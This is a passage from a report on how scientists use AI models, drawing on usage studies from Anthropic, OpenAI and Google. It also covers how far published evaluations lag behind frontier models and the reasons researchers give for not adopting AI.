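The comparison does show that scientists who use Claude choose tasks sensibly. They use it for statistics and plots, and not for physical work. If these users' main problem were not knowing what the models do well, there would be large groups of tasks that AI does well and nobody delegates. Anthropic found no such pattern across the ranking. So when these users rarely use AI for a task, they mostly look like David's rational non-adopters. But the ratios don't distinguish a session that corrected one line of code from one that replaced a day's work, so users could be choosing the right tasks and still delegating too little of each.

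People appear to give Claude much larger jobs in Claude Science, a product for researchers that Anthropic released in a test version on 30 June, than in the company's ordinary chatbot. 新智元 reports that in Anthropic's separate sample of Claude Science sessions, Claude did work that would take a person 10.3 hours on average, more than twice the figure for ordinary Claude. Claude worked largely by itself in more than 70 per cent of sessions, compared with 23.7 per cent on ordinary Claude. Over 80 per cent of the tasks needed doctoral-level knowledge. Generating ideas made up 8 per cent of sessions, in line with the time researchers spend on it, and sessions on how proteins and drug molecules bind were 5.6 times as common as on ordinary Claude. People who try a specialist test product within weeks of its release are probably keener than most, so the product itself probably doesn't explain all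 of the difference.

### Academics using ChatGPT

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) sampled people instead of conversations. It covers 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in OpenAI's free plan for academic researchers, so the team knew they were academics without guessing from their messages. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor while at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chatterji while also holding a post at Duke University. The sample includes more than 580,000 messages about science from ChatGPT and Codex, or about 320 per person. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), software sorted the messages by research activity, and the team looked only at the labels.

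Reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27 per cent. These averages count each scientist equally, regardless of how many messages they sent.

Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, on average. The share was 38 per cent for writing and 34 per cent each for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request took more expertise. The records don't show whether scientists followed up because the answer was poor or because they were careful. They also don't show whether scientists who didn't follow up checked the answer themselves, accepted it without checking, or gave up and did the job themselves.

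Liao and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. In about 35 per cent of the messages about ideas, scientists asked for help with a specific question of their own. In 36 per cent they asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in 23 per cent they asked it to propose what to study. Scientists asked for proposals mostly while they were still looking for a direction, and supplied the question themselves once they had one.

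Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that scientists who get ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which relays Nature's report on the study. Liao told Nature that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers. More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, which worries Bik because many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review. But some of them may have been asking for critiques of their own drafts, which breaks no rule.

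### What ChatGPT's academic users say about it

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. On average they estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was highest for research software, at 2.83, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35. A ratio of 2.83 means AI removes about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 1/2.83). The most common complaint, from 45.4 per cent, was the time it takes to check and correct the output.

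The survey's best-known result is that 98 per cent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The figure comes from asking them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimate how long it would take with AI. About 22 per cent answered three years or less, and half answered four to seven. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31 per cent choosing three years or less, compared with 10 per cent of engineers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this measures expectations, not observed acceleration. Half of the reasons respondents gave were about finishing tasks faster, and only 23 per cent were about finding more promising questions.

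Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the productivity estimates. He told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The respondents had also signed up for free access to ChatGPT, and only about one in seven of the 1,819 answered the survey.

OpenAI had published figures on science once before, in January 2026, but grouped by topic instead of by type of user. *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) counted nearly 1.3 million people a week who discussed advanced science or mathematics with ChatGPT, whether or not they were researchers. Weekly messages on those topics rose by 47 per cent during 2025, to nearly 8.4 million, or six or seven per person. The academics in the November study sent at least 17 a week, even if their messages were spread over the whole period from July to early November.

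In the January report, scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculation, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). In November, writing was still near the top, but slightly behind reading. Zhicheng Lin, who studies science itself at Yonsei University in South Korea, said of the November results that scientists still make limited use of AI for data and software, and that its full potential remains untapped, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). The scientists in that sample had access to OpenAI's latest models. Lin's assessment, which comes from outside the AI industry, is close to this report's definition of the gap.

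### Gemini, specialised models and the backlog of hypotheses

The largest figure comes from Google's study with Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group. Codreanu and colleagues began with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, including its app, Google's AI search mode and the interface that programmers use. Only some of these were scientific, so one classifier removed personal and educational conversations, a filter kept the occupations in which research is concentrated, and another classifier picked out the scientific work, using the OECD's definitions of research. Because the 15 million counts interactions before this filtering, it is not comparable with Anthropic's 207,049 sessions, all of which Anthropic had already classed as research.

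The team found that scientists use Gemini more than their share of employment would predict, and that use in a country rises with the size of its scientific workforce. They matched the conversations to MIT FutureTech's list of scientific tasks. People used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

The Google study adds data on specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 of them, from protein structure to weather forecasting, and traced how often papers cite them. Scientists in their survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They used specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things, and Gemini for the work around those tasks, with little overlap. A study of chatbot records alone would therefore miss much of how a structural biologist uses AI.

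Codreanu and colleagues call the two kinds of model complements, which in economics means that when one becomes cheaper or better, people use more of the other, as with printers and ink. A division of labour is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a laboratory can use a centrifuge and a payroll system for different jobs without either affecting use of the other. Showing that the models are complements would take data on whether scientists who adopt one then use more of the other.

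Google recruited the survey's 637 scientists through online panels. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and mostly put the time back into research. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking the output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three quarters, so if the seven hours don't already allow for checking, the true saving is noticeably smaller.

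About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions. The growing backlog is good evidence that many scientists are not limited by a lack of ideas, though losing a technician or a grant would also increase a laboratory's backlog, with or without AI. Automation offers limited help so far. James Zou of Stanford, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

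### Where the studies agree and clash

| | Anthropic | Liao and colleagues | Codreanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 207,049 research sessions | Over 580,000 scientific messages | About 15 million interactions, before filtering |
| How they found scientists | Software judged the content | Academics enrolled in a free plan | Software judged occupation and content |
| Main uses | Data analysis, writing | Reading, writing | Analysis, coding, manuscripts |
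| Survey | 528, mostly AI users in life and health sciences | 251 members of the plan | 637 from online panels |

The most obvious difference between the two companies' records is in what scientists ask for most, which is data analysis in Anthropic's and reading in OpenAI's. Some of this difference is probably real, since the survey of social scientists suggested that programmers favour Claude. But the companies also measure usage differently, OpenAI by message and Anthropic by session. If a scientist sends 20 messages to polish an abstract and one that starts an hour's analysis in Codex, 95 per cent of her messages are about writing. Anthropic would count the same work as two sessions, one of them for analysis. Message counts therefore understate how much work scientists delegate, especially as agents get better at working alone and need fewer messages.

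Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on ideas also measure different things, a share of sessions and a share of people. Ideas make up 4.2 per cent of Claude sessions, while 68 per cent of academics on ChatGPT use it for ideas. A scientist who sends three messages about ideas out of 320 counts towards the 68 per cent, even though those messages are under 1 per cent of her total. Both figures fit a scientist who asks about ideas occasionally and about her statistics all the time.

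The surveys' estimates of time saved are consistent with each other, though they look high. If work takes r times as long without AI, a scientist who spends h hours a week working with AI saves (r − 1)h hours. With OpenAI's ratio of 1.9, saving seven hours requires about 7.8 hours of work with AI, which would take nearly 15 hours without it. But SciNet implies that a scientist with a 40-hour week has fewer than 15 hours for research, and some of that is physical work that a chatbot can't do. Scientists may work longer weeks, or save much of the time on teaching and administration. Otherwise, either SciNet's figure for research time is too low or the scientists overestimate how much time AI saves them.

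Anthropic's and Google's studies both suggest that AI helps little with physical work. Anthropic found hardly any use for it, and many of Google's respondents reported that their bottlenecks had moved to physical work. The chance that a model does such a job correctly is close to zero, so by the delegation sum in the section on tests, declining to delegate it adds nothing to the gap. OpenAI's and Google's surveys both show that checking, which counts against delegating in that sum, takes scientists a noticeable amount of time.

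### Sellers studying their own users

Each company studied customers of its own product and chose which questions to ask. OpenAI published its study a week before it planned to reopen applications for the academic plan. Anthropic's comparison makes Claude Science, its own research product, look much better for serious work. The numbers may still be right, and some are unflattering, such as the time scientists lose to checking. But no company has published a count of scientists who tried its model and stopped using it, which would be valuable evidence about the gap but bad publicity for the company.

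The samples also lean towards people who like AI. The scientists in OpenAI's sample applied for access, and Hall notes that Google's online panels may have over-represented frequent users. Enthusiasts would inflate the figures for time saved and optimism, so those figures are less reliable. However, the bias strengthens the evidence that use is shallow. If even volunteers with free access to the latest ChatGPT models devote over half of their messages to reading and writing, other scientists are unlikely to be handing over harder work.

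Outsiders can't check how the software sorted the messages. In all three studies, AI models labeled the messages, and people were kept from reading them to protect privacy. Anthropic published its error rates and classifier prompts, so another team could at least try the prompts on its own transcripts. Critics told Nature that nobody could verify OpenAI's sorting by hand. The companies could fix this with little effort. OpenAI had 251 scientists willing to answer questions, and it could have asked some of them to label a sample of their own messages, then compared their labels with the software's.

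Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer the companies' own questions instead of outsiders'. Public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it independently. The same arrangement would let an outside team study how many scientists stopped using Claude and what they had last asked it to do.

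## Why published studies describe older models

Usage records show what scientists ask AI to do, but not what they think it could do. Scientists learn what most research tools can do by reading papers. This works badly for AI because a paper takes months or years to appear, and by then newer models have usually overtaken the ones it covers. Even a scientist who follows the literature closely can therefore have a badly outdated picture of what AI can do.

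### From the first test to the journal page

On 25 October 2024, the researchers Cheung and Zhang questioned OpenAI's GPT-4o, through a paid ChatGPT subscription, for a study of how the model represents the nature of science. *Science & Education* published the study on 11 February 2026. Cheung and Zhang had revised it as late as November 2025 without questioning a newer model, according to Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026).

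The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI, shows how far the models moved in the meantime. It combines benchmarks, or standard tests, in areas such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Developers don't all run the same benchmarks, so a plain average would be unfair. Epoch AI instead uses item-response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

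1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores about 50% on the benchmark, after adjusting for guessing. Epoch AI sets the ability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Only differences between models' points are meaningful. The highest ability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

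| Date | Event | Highest ECI score available | GPT-4o's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 128.8 | 0 |
| 25 October 2024 | Cheung and Zhang question GPT-4o | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 8 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | 142.7 | 14 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 147.1 | 18 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 150.0 | 21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, in the month of the last revision | 153.1 | 24 |
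| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 27 |
| 11 February 2026 | The study appears | 156.2 | 27 |

GPT-4o was already 8 points behind the frontier when Cheung and Zhang tested it, and it fell nearly 20 points further behind before the journal published the result. Their title names GPT-4o, so attentive readers will know which model they tested. The 2024 results still describe GPT-4o, but it would be a mistake to read them as a description of AI in 2026.

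### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured this distance across thousands of papers. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or names such as ChatGPT and Claude, and found 112,303 records. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. Most were about medicine or fell outside the five fields they had planned to compare (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning). These papers evaluated the models themselves, whereas Trišović and colleagues, described earlier, studied models that scientists used as research tools.

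For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model that its authors had tested:

gap = (highest ECI score available on the test date) − (ECI score of the tested model)

They could calculate the gap for about 12,700 papers. The median was 10.45 points and grew by 4.07 points a year, revised from 10.85 and 5.53 in the first version of the study, from May 2026. According to Epoch AI, 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, a gap of 10.45 is about nine months of progress. Over the period they studied, the highest score rose by about 12.5 points a year, and the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast.

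The median was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv papers. Across fields, it ranged from 3.09 in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a date for the tests. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52. Perhaps authors who record their dates also choose newer models, or perhaps 180 days is too short.

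The other assumption concerns 1,897 papers whose authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which has run on many models. Gringras and Salahshoor scored all of these as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If every author had used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the median for all papers would be 2.21. That figure is too low, because authors who did name their model had often used an older one. Leaving out these papers gives a median of 7.49. The gap on the day of the test is therefore probably smaller than 10.45, though it is above zero in every version of the calculation.

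A scientist reading a paper is concerned instead with how old the model is on the day the paper comes out. The nearest figure is 14.84 points, or about a year of progress, which Gringras and Salahshoor got by assuming no delay between test and publication. Anyone who finds the paper a year later is about two years behind.

### Time, tier and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into three parts: the time since a model's release, the choice of a weaker model from the same company's range, and settings that authors leave unreported or choose poorly.

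Iacono measured the delay directly, in days, for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. By then, a newer version of at least one tested model was available in 35 of the 40 cases, and the researchers had clearly rerun any of the tests on a successor in only three. Iacono picked the studies for variety and coded them alone, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, in a two-day project. His figures therefore describe only those 40 studies, but the difference between journals and preprints matches the much larger audit.

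Slow journals are only part of the reason. Three of Iacono's preprints went online on 15 July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old. In another case, researchers used GPT-5 to polish the English of a paper about students' experience of a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model 758 days old. They couldn't have swapped the chatbot after the students had used it, but the case shows that researchers can use a newer model for one task while publishing results about an older one.

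Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine that the research database PubMed listed for January 2023 to June 2026. The time between the release of a study's newest model and the study's publication grew from four months to about eighteen. Randomised trials, which doctors trust most, tested models about fourteen months older than those in other kinds of study.

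Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. In 62 per cent of the trials, the developer had discontinued the model's family. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other research. This suggests that a trial can stay current if its organisers choose a family that will continue, but they have to guess which one when the trial starts.

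Testing a weaker model tier can put a study as far behind as a year's delay. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released twelve days later, a score of 143.6. That 18-point gap is more than a year of progress at the current rate. Testing a top model at a high effort setting can cost ten to a hundred times more per token (a word or piece of one) than testing a smaller model from the same company, so a group without the budget for it has a reason to use the smaller one.

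Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose authors had used the weaker of two related models released within 90 days of each other. The median difference between the models was 12.63 points, but this figure depends on the release date used for GPT-4. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the data. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes these papers and lowers the median to 8.54.

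Settings are the hardest part to measure, because authors rarely report them. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Among papers on such models with readable full text, 21.2 per cent reported whether this mode was on. Of papers on models that can use tools, such as web search or a code runner, 5.6 per cent reported whether the model had them. Unreported settings may still have been good ones, so these figures measure how often papers reported settings, not how well researchers used the models.

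Small handicaps compound quickly, though. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, it keeps 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a benchmark of software repairs, on which nine successive steps lower the success rate from 80.8 to 9.9 per cent. They measured only three of the steps, which also involved switching to an older model, and estimated the other six. The example therefore shows how losses multiply but not how large they usually are.

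Authors often drop the model's name from their conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of this rose by 23 per cent with each year of publication. For example, "GPT-4o mini, without tools, missed these diagnoses" becomes "language models fail at diagnosis", and a busy reader has no reason to suspect that a newer model might do better.

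### Whether the old findings still hold

A study of an old model can still be right about new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they measured how far the studied models were behind the frontier, not whether the studies' conclusions were true, and they did not rerun any of the studies. They also did not study how readers respond to the papers. Their example of a clinician who sees a headline about AI failing at diagnosis and concludes that language models can't do it is hypothetical. In their main test, they found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far behind the models were, so sceptics don't seem to be choosing old models to make AI look bad.

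Some conclusions change a great deal. Iacono cites OpenAI's results on the same software-repair benchmark, where GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9 per cent. The test set-ups differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement, but a programmer who dismissed GPT-4o would probably want to try GPT-5. Iacono expects claims about what AI can and cannot do to go out of date fastest. He thinks findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, often last longer, and that findings about patterns of error fall somewhere in between.

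The argument became public over *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). Members of the public acted out medical scenarios and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for advice. When the study appeared in February 2026, ChatGPT had already reached GPT-5.2. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose pointed out how few models the team had tested. The article also quotes Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, who thinks new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

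The computer scientist Ehud Reiter defends the study while agreeing that scores go out of date quickly. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, he reports that people using the models identified a relevant condition 34 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 55 to 67 per cent for people who looked for information in other ways, such as with a search engine. The models did much better when they received the scenario directly, so the problem arose in the conversation with the patient and not from a lack of medical knowledge. Reiter argues that a weakness shared by several models may be a basic limitation of the technology, and that anyone who thinks a newer model has overcome it must show this with data.

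Reiter is right that improvement needs evidence, but three models from the same period are weak evidence of a lasting limit. OpenAI and Meta released GPT-4o and Llama 3 within a month of each other in 2024, so a weakness they share could belong to that generation. Failures that recur across generations are more convincing. For example, when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of their projects to a newer model from a different company, it failed in nearly the same ways as the first. Old studies are therefore more useful for learning how models go wrong than for deciding whether a task is beyond them. A scientist who reads in a 2026 journal that AI cannot do some analysis would do better to spend an hour testing a current model than to accept the published score.

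### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist for such studies, called VERSIO-AI. Authors would report 13 items.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of the tests |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Model tier and the reason for choosing it; 5. Whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier; 6. What the model was compared with, such as human experts |
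| Settings | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and search; 10. Agent software around the model; 11. Prompting strategy |
| Results | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

They want journals to reject without review any paper that lacks item 1, item 5 or, where the model has a reasoning mode, item 7. Authors could supply all three in about two sentences. Their template for journals instead requires items 1 and 3, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. There is a strong argument for the template's rule, since missing test dates are a large part of why their own estimate of the gap is so uncertain.

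A checklist would help readers recognise an old result but would not update it. Gringras and Salahshoor also ask funders to pay for access to stronger models, though they have not estimated how much this or the checklist would narrow the gap. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028. Iacono suggests a cheaper way to deal with the delay. Before running a study, researchers would pick a small set of informative cases, such as the hardest ones. If an important conclusion might have changed by the time of publication, they would rerun only those cases on a newer model and publish the outcome as a dated supplement. Under this plan, Cheung and Zhang might have put a few of their questions to GPT-5 during the last round of revisions.

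### One disappointing trial

Personal experience can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a scientist tries a free chatbot in 2023, asks for references on her subject and gets invented ones. She decides that AI is unreliable and doesn't try again. Two years later, her opinion still rests on one question she asked an outdated model.

Bad first impressions last longer than good ones, because only good ones lead to more trials. Suppose a model gets a kind of task right 30 per cent of the time, and scientists give up if it fails on their first try. Seventy per cent will give up. The rest will keep using it, and will soon learn how often it fails and when a newer model does better. If the next model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, those who gave up won't know. If everyone had tried five tasks before deciding, only 17 per cent (0.7^5) would have seen nothing but failures.

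Giving up on a tool after one trial is usually reasonable, because most tools change slowly. A scientist who tested a microscope and found it poor could safely ignore it for years. The same habit works badly with frontier AI, which gains 14 ECI points a year. A trial of a light model can also be out of date on the day it happens. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, scores about the same as o1, from December 2024, so someone who tried it when it came out would have seen roughly what the best model could do a year and a half earlier.

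The evidence that this happens to scientists is indirect. Few researchers have an institution that pays for their main AI tool, and many use free ones, so many first trials have probably involved weaker models. People who keep using AI appear to learn what it is good at, since Anthropic's records show them choosing the tasks it does best. But the surveys described earlier don't show which model non-users last tried, or when. Some of the 34 per cent in Nature's poll who never use AI in their research may never have tried it, and others may have tested a current model thoroughly and decided against it. Asking non-users those two questions would show how many are judging a model that has since been replaced.

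## What scientists say keeps them from using AI, and what changed some minds

Several teams have asked non-users why they stay away from AI, but researchers have rarely asked them which model they last tried. Few non-users say they don't know the tools. More say they want to keep their own skills, object to AI on ethical grounds, don't need it, or tried it and found it slow or wrong. Scientists who have published accounts of changing their minds had mostly doubted what the models could do, and none describes giving up an ethical objection.

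The fullest list of reasons comes from *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which covered 868 scientists who write code. Nearly all worked at American universities, and many were graduate students. The researchers asked those who had never tried AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, why. In July and August 2025, 210 people wrote an answer. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by reason, counting an answer under each reason it included.

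| Reason for not using AI to program | Mentions in 210 answers |
|---|---|
| AI would keep them from developing their own skills | 45 |
| Ethical objections, including harm to the environment (25) | 45 |
| Too little programming, or too simple, to need it | 42 |
| No time saved | 41 |
| Inaccurate code or answers | 40 |
| Existing tools are good enough | 21 |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 |
| Privacy | 10 |
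| They enjoy programming | 9 |
| Learning the tools takes too long | 9 |
| Lack of interest, unusual software, technical problems, cost and others | 21 |

The 19 mentions of unfamiliarity are probably an undercount, because people can't report a gap they don't know about. Someone who complained about buggy code may have been judging an old or free model. Of the 609 respondents who named the AI tool they mainly used, 391 named ChatGPT and 9 named Claude Code, so most non-users had probably rejected a chatbot rather than a coding agent.

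### Wrong answers and the cost of checking them

When researchers choose from a list of barriers, they most often choose distrust of the output. Ithaka S+R, a non-profit group that studies universities, surveyed American faculty in February and March 2024, and under 3 per cent of those invited replied. Seventy-four per cent of respondents called inaccuracy a moderate or large barrier to using generative AI in their research, and 4 per cent said it was no barrier.

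The survey also gives a rare estimate of how many scientists had tried AI and stopped. Of the 770 biomedical researchers who took part, 63 per cent had used generative AI in their research, but 60 per cent were not using it at the time. Since at most 40 per cent were still using it, at least 23 per cent had stopped, which is more than a third of those who had tried it. Three quarters of those who had used AI to correct grammar rated the results good or very good, but most of those who had used it to draft grant proposals or generate hypotheses rated them fair or worse. These ratings are now out of date, but nobody knows how many of the people who stopped have tried again.

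In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) found signs of distrust when they watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, explore the literature with AI tools while thinking aloud. The tools included Elicit, which summarises papers with a language model. Eight of the 15 checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes the same ones several times. Seven said the output sounded equally confident whether or not the question had a clear answer. One had stopped using AI tools because they always produced an answer, even an irrelevant one.

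Because of the uniform tone, checking takes a lot of work even when errors are rare. If one reference in twenty is wrong and nothing marks it, a careful scientist has to check all twenty, just as she would if ten were wrong. With a better model she has fewer references to correct, but she still has to check them all until she trusts it enough to check only a sample. All 15 participants looked for shortcuts, such as checking whether they recognised an author or how often others had cited the paper. An expert can rely on recognising authors, but a student new to the field can't.

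*Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research* (Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic method from a doctoral student in psychology. His group extracts information from 50 papers by hand, compares the AI's answers with its own, and lets the AI process another 1,000 papers once it reaches 99 per cent accuracy. This saves a lot of work, but the check is weaker than it seems. Even if the AI got all 50 papers right, its true error rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/50), at 95 per cent confidence), or 58 papers in 1,000. Checking several facts in each paper would make the test stricter.

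Forty-one of the programmers' answers said that AI had saved no time, often because finding the fault in somebody else's code takes longer than writing one's own. Other scientists report large savings on the same kind of work. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, told APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, that a chat of 10 to 15 minutes can replace four or five hours of coding. The length of the job explains part of the disagreement. By the delegation calculation in the section on tests, a task that takes 20 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to describe and check is worth delegating only if the model gets it right more than three quarters of the time. Even a perfect model would save only five minutes. One non-user said that programs under 100 lines were easier to write without AI, which may still be true.

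Distrust doesn't always stop scientists from using AI. Chakravorti and her colleagues randomly split their sample, sending half a survey about "AI" and the other half the same questions about "machine learning", the older statistical methods that social scientists use to classify and predict. In the first group, about 73 per cent had used AI in their research, but only 36 per cent expressed high acceptance of it. In the second, 60 per cent had used machine learning and 52 per cent expressed high acceptance. Only 284 of the 8,000 people invited gave usable answers, though the random split makes the comparison between the groups more reliable than either group's figures alone.

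*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports a similar result among climate scientists who had written an assessment with an AI assistant. All of them estimated that the AI had made them at least twice as fast, but none trusted it fully, and 31 per cent did not trust it at all. The paper's percentages fit a group of 13.

Many researchers manage their distrust of AI by choosing which tasks to give it. Ten of the 15 people whom Gautam and Choi watched used it only for low-stakes work, such as organising papers or getting an overview. The software engineering researchers in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* also used it much less for designing research than for writing and coding. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI, and many of the scientists among them also thought it too unreliable for core work such as generating hypotheses,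 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI*. Yet 91 per cent of the scientists wanted more help from AI in future. Anthropic sells AI and so has reason to publicise the 91 per cent figure, but it suggests that these scientists were open to using AI more as it improves.

### Time, money, rules and confidential data

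Lack of time and training is a common complaint but seldom the main one. *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026), a survey of 272 university staff in the summer of 2025, found these problems spread fairly evenly across the groups it compared. Nearly half of the respondents were administrative or support staff, so the result applies only loosely to research. In Ithaka's survey, more than a fifth of biomedical researchers were not at all familiar with how to apply generative AI to research, and another 37 per cent were only slightly familiar. They were much more familiar with AI in general than with its uses in the laboratory.

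Cost came up only once as a reason in the programmers' 210 answers. Because some chatbots are free, price stops few people from trying AI, but it does affect which model they try and how much work they can give it. A doctoral student in sociology told Chakravorti and colleagues that $40 a month for the latest ChatGPT was a lot of money and could create inequality between researchers. The social scientists Messing and Tucker also expect richer universities to pull ahead, because coding agents are expensive to use to their full potential (*The train has left the station*, Brookings, early 2026).

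How often scientists cite unclear rules as a barrier depends on the survey's format. When Ithaka listed uncertainty about good practice in research integrity as a possible barrier, 47 per cent of biomedical researchers called it a major one. O'Brien's categories came from what people wrote unprompted, and none of them concerns unclear rules. Perhaps scientists agree when asked that the rules are vague, but don't avoid AI for that reason. The subject also matters, because O'Brien asked only about programming, and journals worry more about AI-written prose and peer review. A political scientist told Chakravorti's team that her field had no clear norms on when to use language models, apart from a shared view that nobody should use one to write a peer review. Editors had told her they were receiving AI-written reviews anyway.

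Confidentiality affects fewer people but can rule out AI entirely for a project. A psychologist in the same interviews worried about what her university's ethics board would say if she put participants' data into a model and the company stored it or used it for training. A researcher in the think-aloud study feared that his prompts could "leak your research question or research data". A medical scientist at a commercial organisation told Anthropic that their group didn't trust AI enough to share data with it. Better answers wouldn't resolve these concerns, which call for a contract specifying what the company may do with the data, or software that keeps the data on the researchers' own computers.

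### Skill, authorship and refusal on principle

The programmers who wanted to protect their skills mostly gave learning as their reason. "I prefer to understand the code I am writing", one wrote, and others accepted that learning would take longer without AI. O'Brien and her colleagues cite some evidence that supports them, a randomised experiment in which researchers at Anthropic found that programmers who used a chatbot understood less of the code and were worse at debugging it, without being significantly faster on average. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result. For a doctoral student, who is there to learn, even a large saving of time might not justify understanding less.

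Experienced users share the worry. Messing and Tucker think their technical skills may weaken if an agent does most of the work, and that students will lose the training they get as research assistants. An assistant professor of sociology told Chakravorti's team about a student who had ChatGPT write her CV, didn't read it, and then asked him for a recommendation. The CV credited her with papers, analyses and theoretical models she had not produced.

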